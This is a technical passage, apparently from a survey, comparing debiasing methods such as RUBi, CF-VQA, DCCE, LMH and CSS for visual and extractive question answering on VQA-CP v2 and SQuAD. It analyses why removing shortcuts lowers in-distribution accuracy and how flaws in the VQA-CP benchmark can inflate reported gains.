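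Ko and colleagues also tested two weaker alternatives. BERT reached only 13.43 with a word-level prior, which gives each token position its own answer frequency, even when trained with Learned-Mixin. They attribute this to the prior's softness, since answers are spread over so many positions that the values of log b differ only slightly. They also tried assigning the tokens random position numbers in increasing order, so that the same word no longer had a fixed position, which raised BERT to 34.63.

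The method also works for other skews, but less well when the prior is less sharp. It raised BERT's score on the full development set from 43.14 to 80.36 when the training answers were all in the second sentence, and from 66.69 to 72.30 when they were in the fifth sentence or later. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, training on first-sentence answers gave 27.99 without the prior and 44.50 with Learned-Mixin. Normal training data gave 69.94, so most of the drop remained. When Ko and colleagues applied the method to all of SQuAD, where answer positions vary enough to prevent a visible bias, BERT's scores barely changed.

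### RUBi: masking the scores

A bias-only model that sees only the question type cannot know that bananas are usually yellow. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, use the whole question instead, and train the question-only model at the same time as the main model. This question-only branch produces a mask, one number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main model's scores z:

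p̂ = softmax(z ⊙ m), with m = σ(n(q))

Here n is a small network, q is the encoded question, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ means multiplication answer by answer. In an example from the paper, the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for "green" and "white". If the banana in the image is yellow, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. As with Bias Product, typical examples produce smaller gradients and exceptions produce larger ones.

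Adding log b shifts the odds between two answers by a fixed factor, whatever their scores, but the mask's effect depends on the size and sign of the main model's scores. The mask multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers positive scores, raises negative ones and leaves scores of zero unchanged.

RUBi has two losses. The cross-entropy of p̂ updates the main model, the mask network, and the question encoder that the main model shares with the branch. A second cross-entropy trains the branch to answer from the question alone. Cadene and colleagues do not pass this loss back to the shared encoder, because it would train the encoder to capture the regularities they want to suppress. After training, they remove the branch and the mask.

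On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised S-MRL's accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five runs. Sampling the training questions to balance answers within each question type gave 42.11%. Almost all of RUBi's gain was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65%. Accuracy on "other" questions, which make up much of the dataset, stayed at about 43.2%. RUBi's overall accuracy was lower with UpDn, at 44.23%.

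### CF-VQA: subtracting the question's effect

Learned-Mixin and RUBi both discard the model of the shortcut before testing. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) object that a question's wording also contains useful information. "What color is the banana?" legitimately suggests that the answer is a color, but it also lets a model guess "yellow" without looking at the image. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the question-only branch at test time and subtracts its effect from the full prediction.

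They describe the prediction as a causal graph. The question and the image each affect the answer directly, and they also affect it indirectly through the knowledge k that the network extracts from the two together. Let Z(q, v, k) be the score of an answer given question q, image v and joint knowledge k. A star marks an input that the model does not receive. A network cannot process a missing input, so CF-VQA puts in a constant c that is the same for every answer, equivalent to a uniform guess. Four effects follow:

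- The total effect is the change from receiving nothing to receiving everything: Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*).
- The natural direct effect of the question is the change from adding the question while the image and the joint knowledge stay blocked: Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*). This is the language prior.
- The total indirect effect is the total effect minus the natural direct effect: Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*).
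- The natural indirect effect is the change from adding the joint knowledge while both direct paths stay blocked: Z(q\*, v\*, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*).

Under the natural indirect effect, only the main model's output varies from answer to answer, so it ranks the answers exactly as the main model would alone. Dropping the branch at test time, as RUBi and Learned-Mixin do, therefore amounts to using the natural indirect effect. CF-VQA uses the total indirect effect. (Niu and Zhang later extended this reading to extractive question answering, where position bias is the direct effect of the passage.)

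The two effects would give the same ranking if the model simply added the branches' scores. They differ because CF-VQA combines the scores in a nonlinear way. In one version, without the image-only branch for simplicity, the combined score is log σ(z_q + z_k), where z_q comes from the question-only branch and z_k from the main model. The total indirect effect is then

log σ(z_q + z_k) − log σ(z_q + c)

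Suppose the image shows a green banana and c = 0. The question-only branch scores "yellow" at 2 and "green" at −2. The main model has learned some of the prior and scores "yellow" at 1.5 and "green" at 1.

| | "yellow" | "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone, z_k | 1.5 | 1 |
| Combined score, log σ(z_q + z_k) | −0.03 | −1.31 |
| Question only, log σ(z_q + c) | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| Total indirect effect | 0.10 | 0.81 |

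The combined score and the main model alone both favor "yellow", but the total indirect effect favors "green". When the question already makes an answer likely, that answer's combined score is close to its maximum of zero, so the image can add little to it. The image can add more to the score of an unlikely answer.

The same formula casts doubt on the claim about useful context. For an answer that the question makes extremely unlikely, such as "yes" to a color question, the total indirect effect approaches z_k − c, so the question-only branch no longer counts against that answer and only the main model can rule it out. The subtraction penalizes common answers, which is not the same as preserving the helpful part of the wording.

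Training uses three cross-entropy losses: one for the combined score, one for the question-only branch, and one for the image-only branch. A fourth loss adjusts only c, so that the question-only prediction is about as sharp as the full one. Otherwise one of the two terms could dominate the subtraction.

Niu and colleagues report 49.74% on VQA-CP v2 for UpDn with a combination that multiplies the sigmoids of the three scores. Song, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect*, list CF-VQA at 53.55%. They also report 46.47% for the same question-only branch with the natural indirect effect, so changing the inference rule adds about seven points. Accuracy rises from 69.95% to 91.15% on yes/no questions but by only 0.2 points on number questions. This fits the penalty on common answers, which helps when the test set reverses the training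 frequencies.

### Two branches for two kinds of language prior

CF-VQA is much weaker than LMH on number questions. Song and colleagues think this is because a single branch cannot capture both the association of particular words with an answer and the uneven frequencies of answers within a question type. Their method, DCCE, has a branch for each. The first is a question-only network like CF-VQA's. The second uses the answer frequencies for the question type, with a learned factor and an entropy penalty like those of LMH. At test time, DCCE subtracts the direct effects of both branches.

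The following scores on VQA-CP v2 are all for UpDn, as Song and colleagues and Niu and colleagues list them:

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 67.05 | 17.48 | 39.61 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 |
| LMH | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |
| CF-VQA | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 |
| DCCE | 59.12 | 91.12 | 45.74 | 46.11 |

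Song and colleagues also counted the test questions that each branch corrected. On number questions, the question-type branch alone corrected 12,746, the question-only branch alone corrected 748, and both corrected another 802. On yes/no questions, the two branches overlapped heavily, with 18,407 corrected by both. The frequencies of "1", "2" and "3" within a question type therefore seem to be a separate problem from the one CF-VQA solves.

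The question-type branch accounts for nearly all of DCCE's advantage in overall OOD accuracy. With that branch alone and the total indirect effect, the model scored 58.93%, 0.19 points below the full method. Even the natural indirect effect, which Song and colleagues equate with LMH, gave 55.98%, well above LMH's published score. One likely reason is the penalty, which they gradually reduce to zero over the first two-thirds of training.

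*Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering (2023)* builds on CF-VQA as well. Its method, PW-VQA, uses a causal graph that also covers biases involving the image. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, list its accuracy as 59.06% overall and 52.89% on number questions.

No method in the table improves accuracy on "other" questions by as much as one point over the baseline. These questions have the most varied answers, and answering them correctly usually requires recognizing something in the image. Suppressing the shortcut evidently helps much less with this than with choosing between "yes" and "no".

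### Counterfactual training samples

CSS (counterfactual samples synthesizing) adds altered training examples to LMH. It hides the objects in the image, or the words in the question, that matter most for the answer, and gives the altered example a new target answer. If the question asks about a banana's color and the banana is hidden, "yellow" is no longer correct. The network then trains on two examples with the same question, and the shortcut's answer is correct for only one of them.

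Song and colleagues list CSS at 58.95% accuracy, nearly seven points above LMH. Accuracy improves most on number questions, from 31.12% to 49.42%, and rises from 72.58% to 84.37% on yes/no questions.

Some researchers separate the results of methods that alter the training distribution, such as CSS, from those of methods that train on the original data. Li and colleagues argue that VQA-CP should test whether a model can overcome a biased training set, and that altering the training distribution avoids this test. The altered data also makes a direct comparison between CSS and CF-VQA or DCCE less informative about their loss functions, though this is no reason to avoid CSS for someone who only wants a better model.

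### Bias models without a named shortcut

All these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, instead assume that patterns a small model can learn are more likely to be shortcuts than patterns that need a large one. They train a lower-capacity and a higher-capacity model together and use the larger one at test time.

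The training prediction is a product of both models' outputs and the overall answer frequencies. The loss is the cross-entropy of this product plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the smaller model's own prediction. Either model could learn a simple pattern, but the second term lowers the loss further if the smaller one learns it.

This incentive does not fully separate the two models, so Clark and colleagues also push them toward conditional independence, the assumption behind Bias Product. They fit the final layer of each model so that it predicts the answer as well as possible on its own. If both models contain the same information, the product of their predictions counts it twice and becomes overconfident. Training can then lower the loss by removing that information from one model.

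This training can also keep the large model from learning useful patterns. For example, "How many" implies a number, but the large model may not learn this because the small model learns it quickly. Clark and colleagues therefore use the small model at test time to rule out answers it considers very improbable. They set the threshold so that it removes the right answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution data.

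They tested the method on VQA-CP v2 with LXMERT as the larger model and a smaller predictor that uses LXMERT's intermediate layers:

| Training of LXMERT | OOD accuracy with answer elimination | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 57.65 |
| Mixed capacity, no independence step | 59.10 | 37.32 |
| Mixed capacity | 68.44 | 66.10 |
| Bias model built from knowledge of the shortcut | – | 70.32 |

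The method comes within two points of the version that is given the shortcut, and it needs the independence step to do so. The baseline scores far above the 43.29% that Peng and colleagues measured for LXMERT on the same benchmark, so these scores are best compared only with each other.

The assumption about capacity has limits. Using two models of the same size gave poor results, often worse than ordinary training. So did training the smaller model first and then freezing it, as in the original two-stage scheme. Clark and colleagues suggest that a fairly strong model trained alone learns much more than the shortcut, so the main model avoids valid ways of answering too. A developer who does not name the shortcut still has to choose a model weak enough to learn little beyond it. Clark and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on 40,000 examples from the shifted test distribution, which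 they kept separate from the final test.

### Generative bias models

A question-only model makes the same prediction for a question whatever the image shows, and it can reproduce only the biases in its finite training set. Generative methods try to model a wider range of biases by adding random variation. They usually use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns noise into artificial features and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce features that are harder for the discriminator to distinguish.

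Li and colleagues' IOG-VQA combines a GAN with distillation, in which a model learns to match other models' predictions. Two teachers guide the model, one for image features and one for question features. Additional networks convert question features into image features and vice versa. Unlike LMH or RUBi, IOG-VQA still uses its bias model at test time, in a weighted average with the main model's probabilities.

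IOG-VQA scores 60.23% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 59.15% for GenB, an earlier method with a generative bias model. On "other" questions it scores 50.43%, more than three points above any method in the UpDn table. But IOG-VQA also replaces the image features and adds an attention mechanism for relations between objects, so the gain may come partly from better image processing.

The paper's comparisons suggest that the GAN accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. UpDn scores 38.84% with a weighted cross-entropy loss, while the new model scores 56.41% with the same loss and no GAN or distillation. Distillation raises this to 57.24%, and adding the GAN raises it to 60.23%. This last gain comes mostly from number questions, where accuracy rises from 24.83% to 42.66%.

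How the models are combined matters more. With IOG-VQA's bias model and RUBi's loss, accuracy is 30.77%, below the ordinary UpDn baseline, and with LMH's loss it is 53.99%. These figures should be treated with some caution because the paper reports two scores, 36.38% and 38.99%, for the same UpDn baseline on VQA-CP v1.

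## Why removing a shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy

A shortcut helps predict the answer as long as the regularity behind it holds. A model that ignores the shortcut will therefore sometimes guess worse on in-distribution (ID) data, however well its developers removed the shortcut. Debiasing methods also cause other losses, which a better method could avoid.

### The value of a prior when the image is unclear

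Suppose "yellow" is the answer to 80% of the training questions about the color of a banana, and "green" is the answer to the other 20%. A test photograph is dark, and what little it shows is twice as likely for a green banana as for a yellow one. Bayes' rule multiplies the answer frequencies by these likelihoods:

yellow : green = 0.8 × 1 : 0.2 × 2 = 2 : 1

"Yellow" is right for 67% of such photographs if the test set has the same answer frequencies as the training set. If the test set reverses those frequencies, the odds of yellow to green are 0.2 × 1 : 0.8 × 2, or 1 : 8, so "yellow" is right for only 11%. A model that doesn't use the prior relies only on the image and answers "green".

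| Answer to the dark photograph | Right with training frequencies | Right with reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow", using the prior | 67% | 11% |
| "green", ignoring the prior | 33% | 89% |

A model that sees only the question and the photograph has to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't be best in both.

The conflict disappears when the image is clear, because both rules then give the same answer. If the photograph favors green by 100 to 1, combining it with the training frequencies gives yellow-to-green odds of 0.8 to 20, and "green" is right for 96% of such photographs. The training frequencies favor yellow by 4 to 1, so the rules disagree only when the image favors green, but by less than 4 to 1.

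The same reasoning gives the loss in accuracy over a whole test set. Suppose every image points to one of the two colors, and to the right one with probability a. A model that follows only the image has accuracy a, whatever the answer frequencies are. A model that also makes the best use of the prior has accuracy a or 0.8, whichever is higher. Ignoring the prior lowers accuracy by 0.8 − a when a is below 0.8, and by nothing otherwise. At odds of 2 to 1, a is 0.67 and the loss is 13 points.

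This explanation assumes that only the answer frequencies change, so yellow bananas and green bananas each look the same in both test sets. VQA-CP satisfies this assumption only roughly, because the objects in the questions can change along with the answers. Adversarial SQuAD doesn't satisfy it, because it changes the passages and not the answers.

### Measuring the unavoidable part

In most datasets, the unavoidable part of the accuracy loss is hard to measure because there is no copy of the data without the shortcut. The three-label task that Clark and colleagues used is an exception, because they added the shortcut themselves as an extra token. They also trained a comparison model on the same sentences with random tokens. That model had no shortcut to learn, so the difference between its ID accuracy and an ordinary model's shows how much accuracy the shortcut adds.

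| What the token does | Ordinary training | Random tokens in training | LMH | Value of the shortcut | Further loss with LMH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right label 80% of the time | 86.49 | 78.94 | 77.65 | 7.55 | 1.29 |
| Names a wrong label 97% of the time | 83.56 | 78.94 | 78.57 | 4.62 | 0.37 |
| Is informative only if a second token has a certain value | 87.90 | 78.86 | 76.65 | 9.04 | 2.21 |

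Most of LMH's loss in this task is therefore unavoidable. Bias Product loses less in the first version, with an ID accuracy of 81.32%, but only because its main model still uses the token. When the tokens are random, Bias Product's accuracy drops to 76.27%, while LMH's barely changes. So a small ID loss can mean a method has left much of the shortcut in place.

These proportions may not apply to VQA, where the words that carry the shortcut are also part of the question, so randomizing them would change what the question asks.

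### Over-correction

A debiased model over-corrects when it gives the shortcut's answer less probability than the remaining evidence supports. In the third version of the task, Bias Product gave the label named by a random token an average probability of 22.5%, when the evidence supported about 33%.

The size of the effect follows from multiplying the two models' probabilities. The bias-only model doesn't receive the second token, so it always gives the named label a probability of about 79%. Where the first token is random and the sentences offer no other clue, the combined prediction should be one third for each label, which requires the main model to give the named label only about 6%. The main model's measured average is higher, presumably because the sentences usually offer clues. With random tokens, Bias Product's accuracy was 71.85%, compared with 75.75% for Learned-Mixin.

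Niu and Zhang describe a similar case in VQA. A photograph shows two older men, one in a blue shirt and one in a white shirt, and the question is what color the older man's shirt is. "Blue" and "white" are both right, but a debiased model lowers the score of "white" because it is the common answer to such questions in the training data.

Their measurements suggest that this is widespread. They held out 8,000 questions from the training set of VQA-CP v2, so the answers that are common in training are also common in this sample. The table compares accuracy on its yes/no questions with accuracy on those in the official test set, where the priors are different:

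| Method | Yes/no, held-out training questions | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|
| LMH | 67.17 | 72.58 |
| CF-VQA | 66.24 | 90.61 |
| CSS | 55.72 | 84.37 |

If the questions are equally hard, a model that ignored the prior would have about the same accuracy on both sets. CF-VQA scores 24 points higher on the shifted set, and CSS scores 29 points higher. Both models seem to favor the answer that was rare in training.

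The banana example shows how over-correction lowers ID accuracy. If a photograph favors yellow by 2 to 1, a model that over-corrects and still answers "green" is right 11% of the time with the training frequencies, but 67% with the reversed ones. Ma and colleagues similarly blame the ID losses on the assumption that the test distribution differs drastically from the training distribution, or even reverses it.

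### Miscalibrated bias-only models

A bias-only model that is too confident can also cause over-correction. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. When a calibrated model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8, "yellow" is right 80% of the time. Xiong, Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when the bias-only model is not calibrated in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021).

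Let P_k be the true in-distribution probability of answer k given the whole input, and b_k the bias-only model's probability. If training with Bias Product succeeds completely, the main model's own probability for k is proportional to P_k / b_k. With two possible answers, the debiased model therefore rejects the best in-distribution answer exactly when b_k is higher than P_k for that answer.

For the dark photograph, P is 0.67 for yellow and b is 0.8, so the debiased model switches to "green". This is again the unavoidable loss of accuracy. For the photograph that favors yellow by 2 to 1, P is 0.89. With a calibrated bias-only model, b is still 0.8 and the answer stays "yellow". But if the bias-only model is overconfident and gives yellow 0.95, the scores are 0.89/0.95 = 0.94 for yellow and 0.11/0.05 = 2.2 for green, so the debiased model answers "green" even though the image and the prior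 both favor yellow.

An underconfident bias-only model has the opposite effect. If b is 0.6, the debiased model still answers "yellow" for the dark photograph, which preserves ID accuracy because the model keeps some of the shortcut.

Xiong and colleagues tested this with BERT on two tasks other than question answering: the three-label sentence task, and checking a claim against evidence. They corrected the bias-only model's probabilities before training the main model. The more flexible of their two corrections learns a linear transformation of the log-probabilities. These are the results on the sentence task with Bias Product, averaged over five runs:

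| Bias-only model | ID: baseline | ID: Bias Product | ID: calibrated | OOD: baseline | OOD: Bias Product | OOD: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the words the two sentences share | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 61.2 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| Same network, trained on a subset of the data | 84.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Sees only the second sentence | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |

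In the first row, calibration removes nearly all of the ID loss. The OOD gains are less certain, since the OOD scores in the first two rows had standard deviations of up to 3.4 points across runs. In the third row, the bias-only model was underconfident, so calibrating it made its predictions sharper and lowered ID accuracy, which fits the theory. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues made the bias-only model less confident by hand, and ID accuracy rose.

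Calibration gave inconsistent improvements in image classification, and with Learned-Mixin it lowered accuracy on the first row's OOD test from 65.5% to 62.7%. The theory does not cover Learned-Mixin because the learned factor g changes the bias-only probabilities during training.

Still, the same algebra suggests why LMH loses so much in-distribution accuracy. With a factor g, the main model can fit the training data perfectly by making its probabilities proportional to P_k / b_k^g. Any value of g then gives the same cross-entropy, and the entropy penalty favors a large one. At g = 2, a bias-only probability of 0.8 for yellow acts like 0.94, which is enough to change the answer for the last photograph to "green". In two of Clark and colleagues' VQA examples, the penalty raised g from 0.11 to 2.34 for the color of a tennis court and from 0.06 to 2.93 for the kind of food in a box. Real networks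 won't fit the data perfectly, so this is a tendency and not a prediction of exactly how much accuracy LMH loses.

### Lost training signal

Debiasing can also leave the network with too little to learn from. In the earlier example with white, red and blue, questions whose answer is "white" supply 80% of the total gradient on the right answers' scores at the start of ordinary training. With Bias Product they supply 47%, and with g = 2 only 11%. The network needs these questions to learn what white looks like, because they come with most of the photographs of white objects.

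Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively shrinks the training set. Ideally, they write, a method would block the shortcut but still make the model solve these examples in another way. They suspect this would require controlling how the model solves individual examples, which changing the combined prediction does not do. Unlike giving up a prior, losing training signal can also lower OOD accuracy, because a network that processes images less well does worse on any test.

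Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) make the same criticism in *Mind the Trade-off*. They compare Bias Product and Learned-Mixin with a method that keeps every example in the loss but trains the model to predict less confidently on the biased ones. They used BERT on the three-label sentence task, with a bias-only model that is given only the second sentence. Their OOD test consists of examples that such a model gets wrong.

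| Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.3 | 76.8 |
| Learned-Mixin | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Bias Product | 83.5 | 79.8 |
| Less confident targets | 84.6 | 78.3 |

The last method gains 1.5 points on the OOD test, so at least some debiasing is possible here without any ID loss. It is less clear whether the restored signal is the reason, because the OOD gain is also the smallest of the three and the model may keep more of the shortcut.

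### Losses on VQA v2 and SQuAD

The following table lists drops in ID accuracy for question-answering models. The VQA scores come from Niu and Zhang, the scores on TriviaQA and the whole SQuAD development set from Clark and colleagues, and the first-sentence scores from Ko and colleagues.

| Network and method | ID test | Baseline | Debiased | ID loss | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, LMH | VQA v2, accuracy | 63.42 | 56.35 | 7.07 | 12.22 |
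| UpDn, CSS | VQA v2, accuracy | 63.42 | 56.98 | 6.44 | 19.16 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA | VQA v2, accuracy | 63.12 | 60.94 | 2.18 | 17.96 |
| S-MRL, RUBi | VQA v2, accuracy | 63.12 | 61.16 | 1.96 | 10.51 |
| Modified BiDAF, LMH | SQuAD, F1 | 80.61 | 75.94 | 4.67 | 9.30 |
| Modified BiDAF, LMH | TriviaQA without location questions in training, exact match | 59.27 | 57.74 | 1.53 | 6.54 |
| BiDAF, Learned-Mixin | SQuAD, first-sentence answers, F1 | 72.91 | 66.79 | 6.12 | 56.43 |
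| BERT, Learned-Mixin | SQuAD, first-sentence answers, F1 | 85.81 | 85.15 | 0.66 | 67.67 |
| XLNet, Learned-Mixin | SQuAD, first-sentence answers, F1 | 87.24 | 82.05 | 5.19 | 60.88 |

A larger out-of-distribution gain does not always come with a larger in-distribution loss. BERT gains 68 points out of distribution and loses less than one in distribution, while UpDn with LMH gains 12 and loses seven.

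The size of the accuracy loss probably depends in part on how well the model uses its context. With normal training, BERT has an F1 above 88 on SQuAD, so it can usually find the answer from the passage without help from the answer's position. UpDn is wrong on more than a third of VQA v2, which leaves many questions where a prior could help. BiDAF, the weakest of the three extractive models, also loses the most accuracy.

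The position shortcut also leaves the main model more to learn than a confident prior in VQA, which can leave almost no gradient. The prior over sentences predicts that the answer starts in the first sentence, but not at which token. If that sentence has 30 tokens and the main model still scores them equally, the correct start token has a combined probability of about 1/30, and the gradient on its score is about −0.97.

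XLNet doesn't fit this explanation, since it is as good at reading comprehension as BERT but loses five points of F1. Its exact-match score fell twice as much, from 78.99 to 68.82. The model must often have found roughly the right words but marked the wrong answer boundaries, which a prior over sentences should not affect. When Niu and Zhang repeated the experiment with the released code, XLNet's F1 fell only from 87.48 to 85.97, so much of the five-point loss may be due to the original training run.

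The drop in accuracy also depends on how strongly the method discourages the shortcut. On the ordinary SQuAD development set, modified BiDAF has an F1 of 80.39 with Learned-Mixin, 78.63 with Bias Product and 75.94 with LMH. The order is reversed on Adversarial SQuAD. However, a better bias-only model can raise both scores. These results use one that ignores pronouns and numbers when it compares words, because the sentences added in Adversarial SQuAD never share those with the question. When it counts all words, LMH's score drops from 75.94 to 74.14 on the ordinary set and from 51.84 to 48.30 on the adversarial one, so at least that part of the loss is avoidable.

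The losses on VQA v2 also fall on different kinds of question:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMH, compared with UpDn | −16.13 | −4.80 | −0.78 |
| CF-VQA, compared with S-MRL | −0.70 | −2.09 | −3.32 |

The two baselines are almost equally accurate on yes/no questions, at 81.19% and 81.83%. VQA v2 has only a weak yes/no prior because of its paired images, so a model that simply ignored the prior should lose little accuracy. CF-VQA does lose little, which suggests that most of LMH's 16-point loss is probably over-correction.

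CF-VQA's small accuracy loss on VQA v2 comes from a copy of the network trained on that dataset, which had only a weak prior to remove. A different copy, trained on VQA-CP v2, scored 66.24% on held-out yes/no questions. The loss on VQA v2 can therefore understate how much accuracy the method loses when the training data are strongly skewed.

### Datasets where ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions

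All these comparisons set a debiased model against its baseline. Other studies compare ID and OOD accuracy across many models for the same task. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that OOD accuracy rose almost linearly with ID accuracy on many datasets, after rescaling both. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found weaker or absent relations on some datasets, but no case where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such cases exist and that the earlier studies missed them because of the models they included.

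Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They pretrained ten copies of one network with different random seeds, then retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds for each copy and between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features, which gave another 24,000 models with a wider range of accuracies.

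For nearly every pretrained copy, more training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. This pattern was clearer among the more varied models. For some copies, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best OOD model was not the best ID model.

To explain the earlier results, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the data, and put all ten pretrained copies in one graph. The decline disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, a pattern Wenzel and colleagues had also reported. Studies that keep only the models with the best ID accuracy cannot show the decline either.

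Five more datasets gave mixed results:

- On Waterbirds, where the link between bird type and background reverses in the test set, there was a clear trade-off.
- There was also a clear one when classifying paper abstracts from different periods.
- For toxic comments, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole network was trained, but minimal when only the last layer was.
- For yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models.
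- For hospital readmissions, they mostly rose together, with no clear trade-off.

A short proof shows that even in linear regression, a shortcut can lower in-distribution (ID) error while raising out-of-distribution (OOD) error. In the proof, some inputs relate to the target in the same way in every dataset, while others equal the target plus noise whose strength depends on the dataset. Adding an input of the second kind lowers the ID error, and it raises the OOD error if the strength of the noise changes enough.

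Teney and colleagues expect trade-offs mainly under large shifts, and note that ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated in earlier question-answering experiments with milder shifts. VQA-CP and SQuAD with first-sentence answers are closer to Waterbirds, since their designers changed the useful regularity on purpose. Both accuracies can still improve even when they are inversely correlated. The best published methods for Camelyon17 build in extra knowledge about the task, and they exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiment.

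## What the benchmark scores measure

Most published results on debiasing in VQA use one pair of test sets, VQA-CP v2 for OOD accuracy and VQA v2 for ID accuracy. Teney, Kafle and colleagues found three faults in how researchers use this pair in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Each fault can make a method look better at generalizing than it is.

### Three faults in the use of VQA-CP

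Many methods exploit the near-inverse relation between the training and test answers in VQA-CP. A method that learns to avoid the usual training answer gains accuracy on the test set even if it uses the image no better than before. LMH's bias-only model even receives the question type, which VQA-CP's designers used to split the data. If the shortcut depended on something else, such as the objects in the image, many of these methods would fail or need considerable changes.

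Most researchers also tune their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set. This is bad practice on any dataset, but it does more harm when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. The best settings for the test set may be far from the best ones for the training distribution, so tuning on the test set fits the model to a shift it is supposed to handle without such tuning.

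The in-distribution score usually comes from a second copy of the network, trained on VQA v2, where the paired images make "yes" and "no" about equally common. A method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse in that dataset, so its drop in in-distribution accuracy looks small.

### Simple baselines

To show how much these faults matter, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built baselines that have no practical use:

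- Random answers: the method draws an answer at random according to the training frequencies for the question type.
- Inverted random answers: it draws from the inverse of those frequencies. If "yes" is the answer to 90% of the training questions of some type, it answers "no" 90% of the time. It ignores very rare answers, which leaves only "1", "2" and "3" as numbers.
- Top answer masked: an ordinary UpDn makes a prediction, and the method returns its second choice.
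- Random-image regularizer: during training, UpDn also receives each question with an image from another question. An extra loss, with weight λ, equals the probability that it then gives to the right answer.

The extra loss in the last baseline is meant to discourage answers that the image doesn't support. But for a question type where the right answer is usually "yes", it mostly lowers the score of "yes", so a large λ can push the model toward the rare answer. These are the scores on the VQA-CP v2 test set:

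| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Inverted random answers | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

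Inverted guessing, which does not use the image, scores higher than LMH's 72.58% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. CF-VQA and DCCE later reached about 91% on yes/no questions, but DCCE's 45.74% on number questions is still lower than the inverted guessing score.

The guesser is useless on "other" questions, but a simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time. The overall scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions and 15% are number questions. Answering those two kinds with inverted guesses, and the rest with an ordinary UpDn trained only on "other" questions (which scores 45.96% on them), would therefore give about 57% overall. That is higher than LMH or CF-VQA, although the network has not been debiased.

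Using test-set scores to decide when to stop training is also risky, because random guessing can beat a trained model on some questions. A network may therefore score best on those questions before it has learned much.

### ID accuracy without retraining

Teney, Kafle and colleagues held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP v2 training set, which gives an ID score for the same copy of the network that takes the OOD test. The table compares it with the usual ID score, from a copy trained on VQA v2:

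| Method | Same copy, held-out questions | Retrained copy, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62 | 31.98 |
| Inverted random answers | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

With λ = 12, the regularizer lowers the score on held-out questions by 10.5 points without retraining, but by only 2.7 with it. The difference is largest on yes/no questions, where the score falls by 15.2 points without retraining and 1.1 with it. Some of the larger loss is unavoidable because a strong prior helps on the held-out questions, but almost none of that unavoidable loss appears in the retrained copy's scores.

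The baselines also put LMH's ID score in a worse light. On the yes/no questions of VQA v2, LMH scores 65.06%, and random answers score 65.55%. (Guessing scores well above 50% probably because annotators disagree, so that "yes" and "no" can both earn credit for the same question.)

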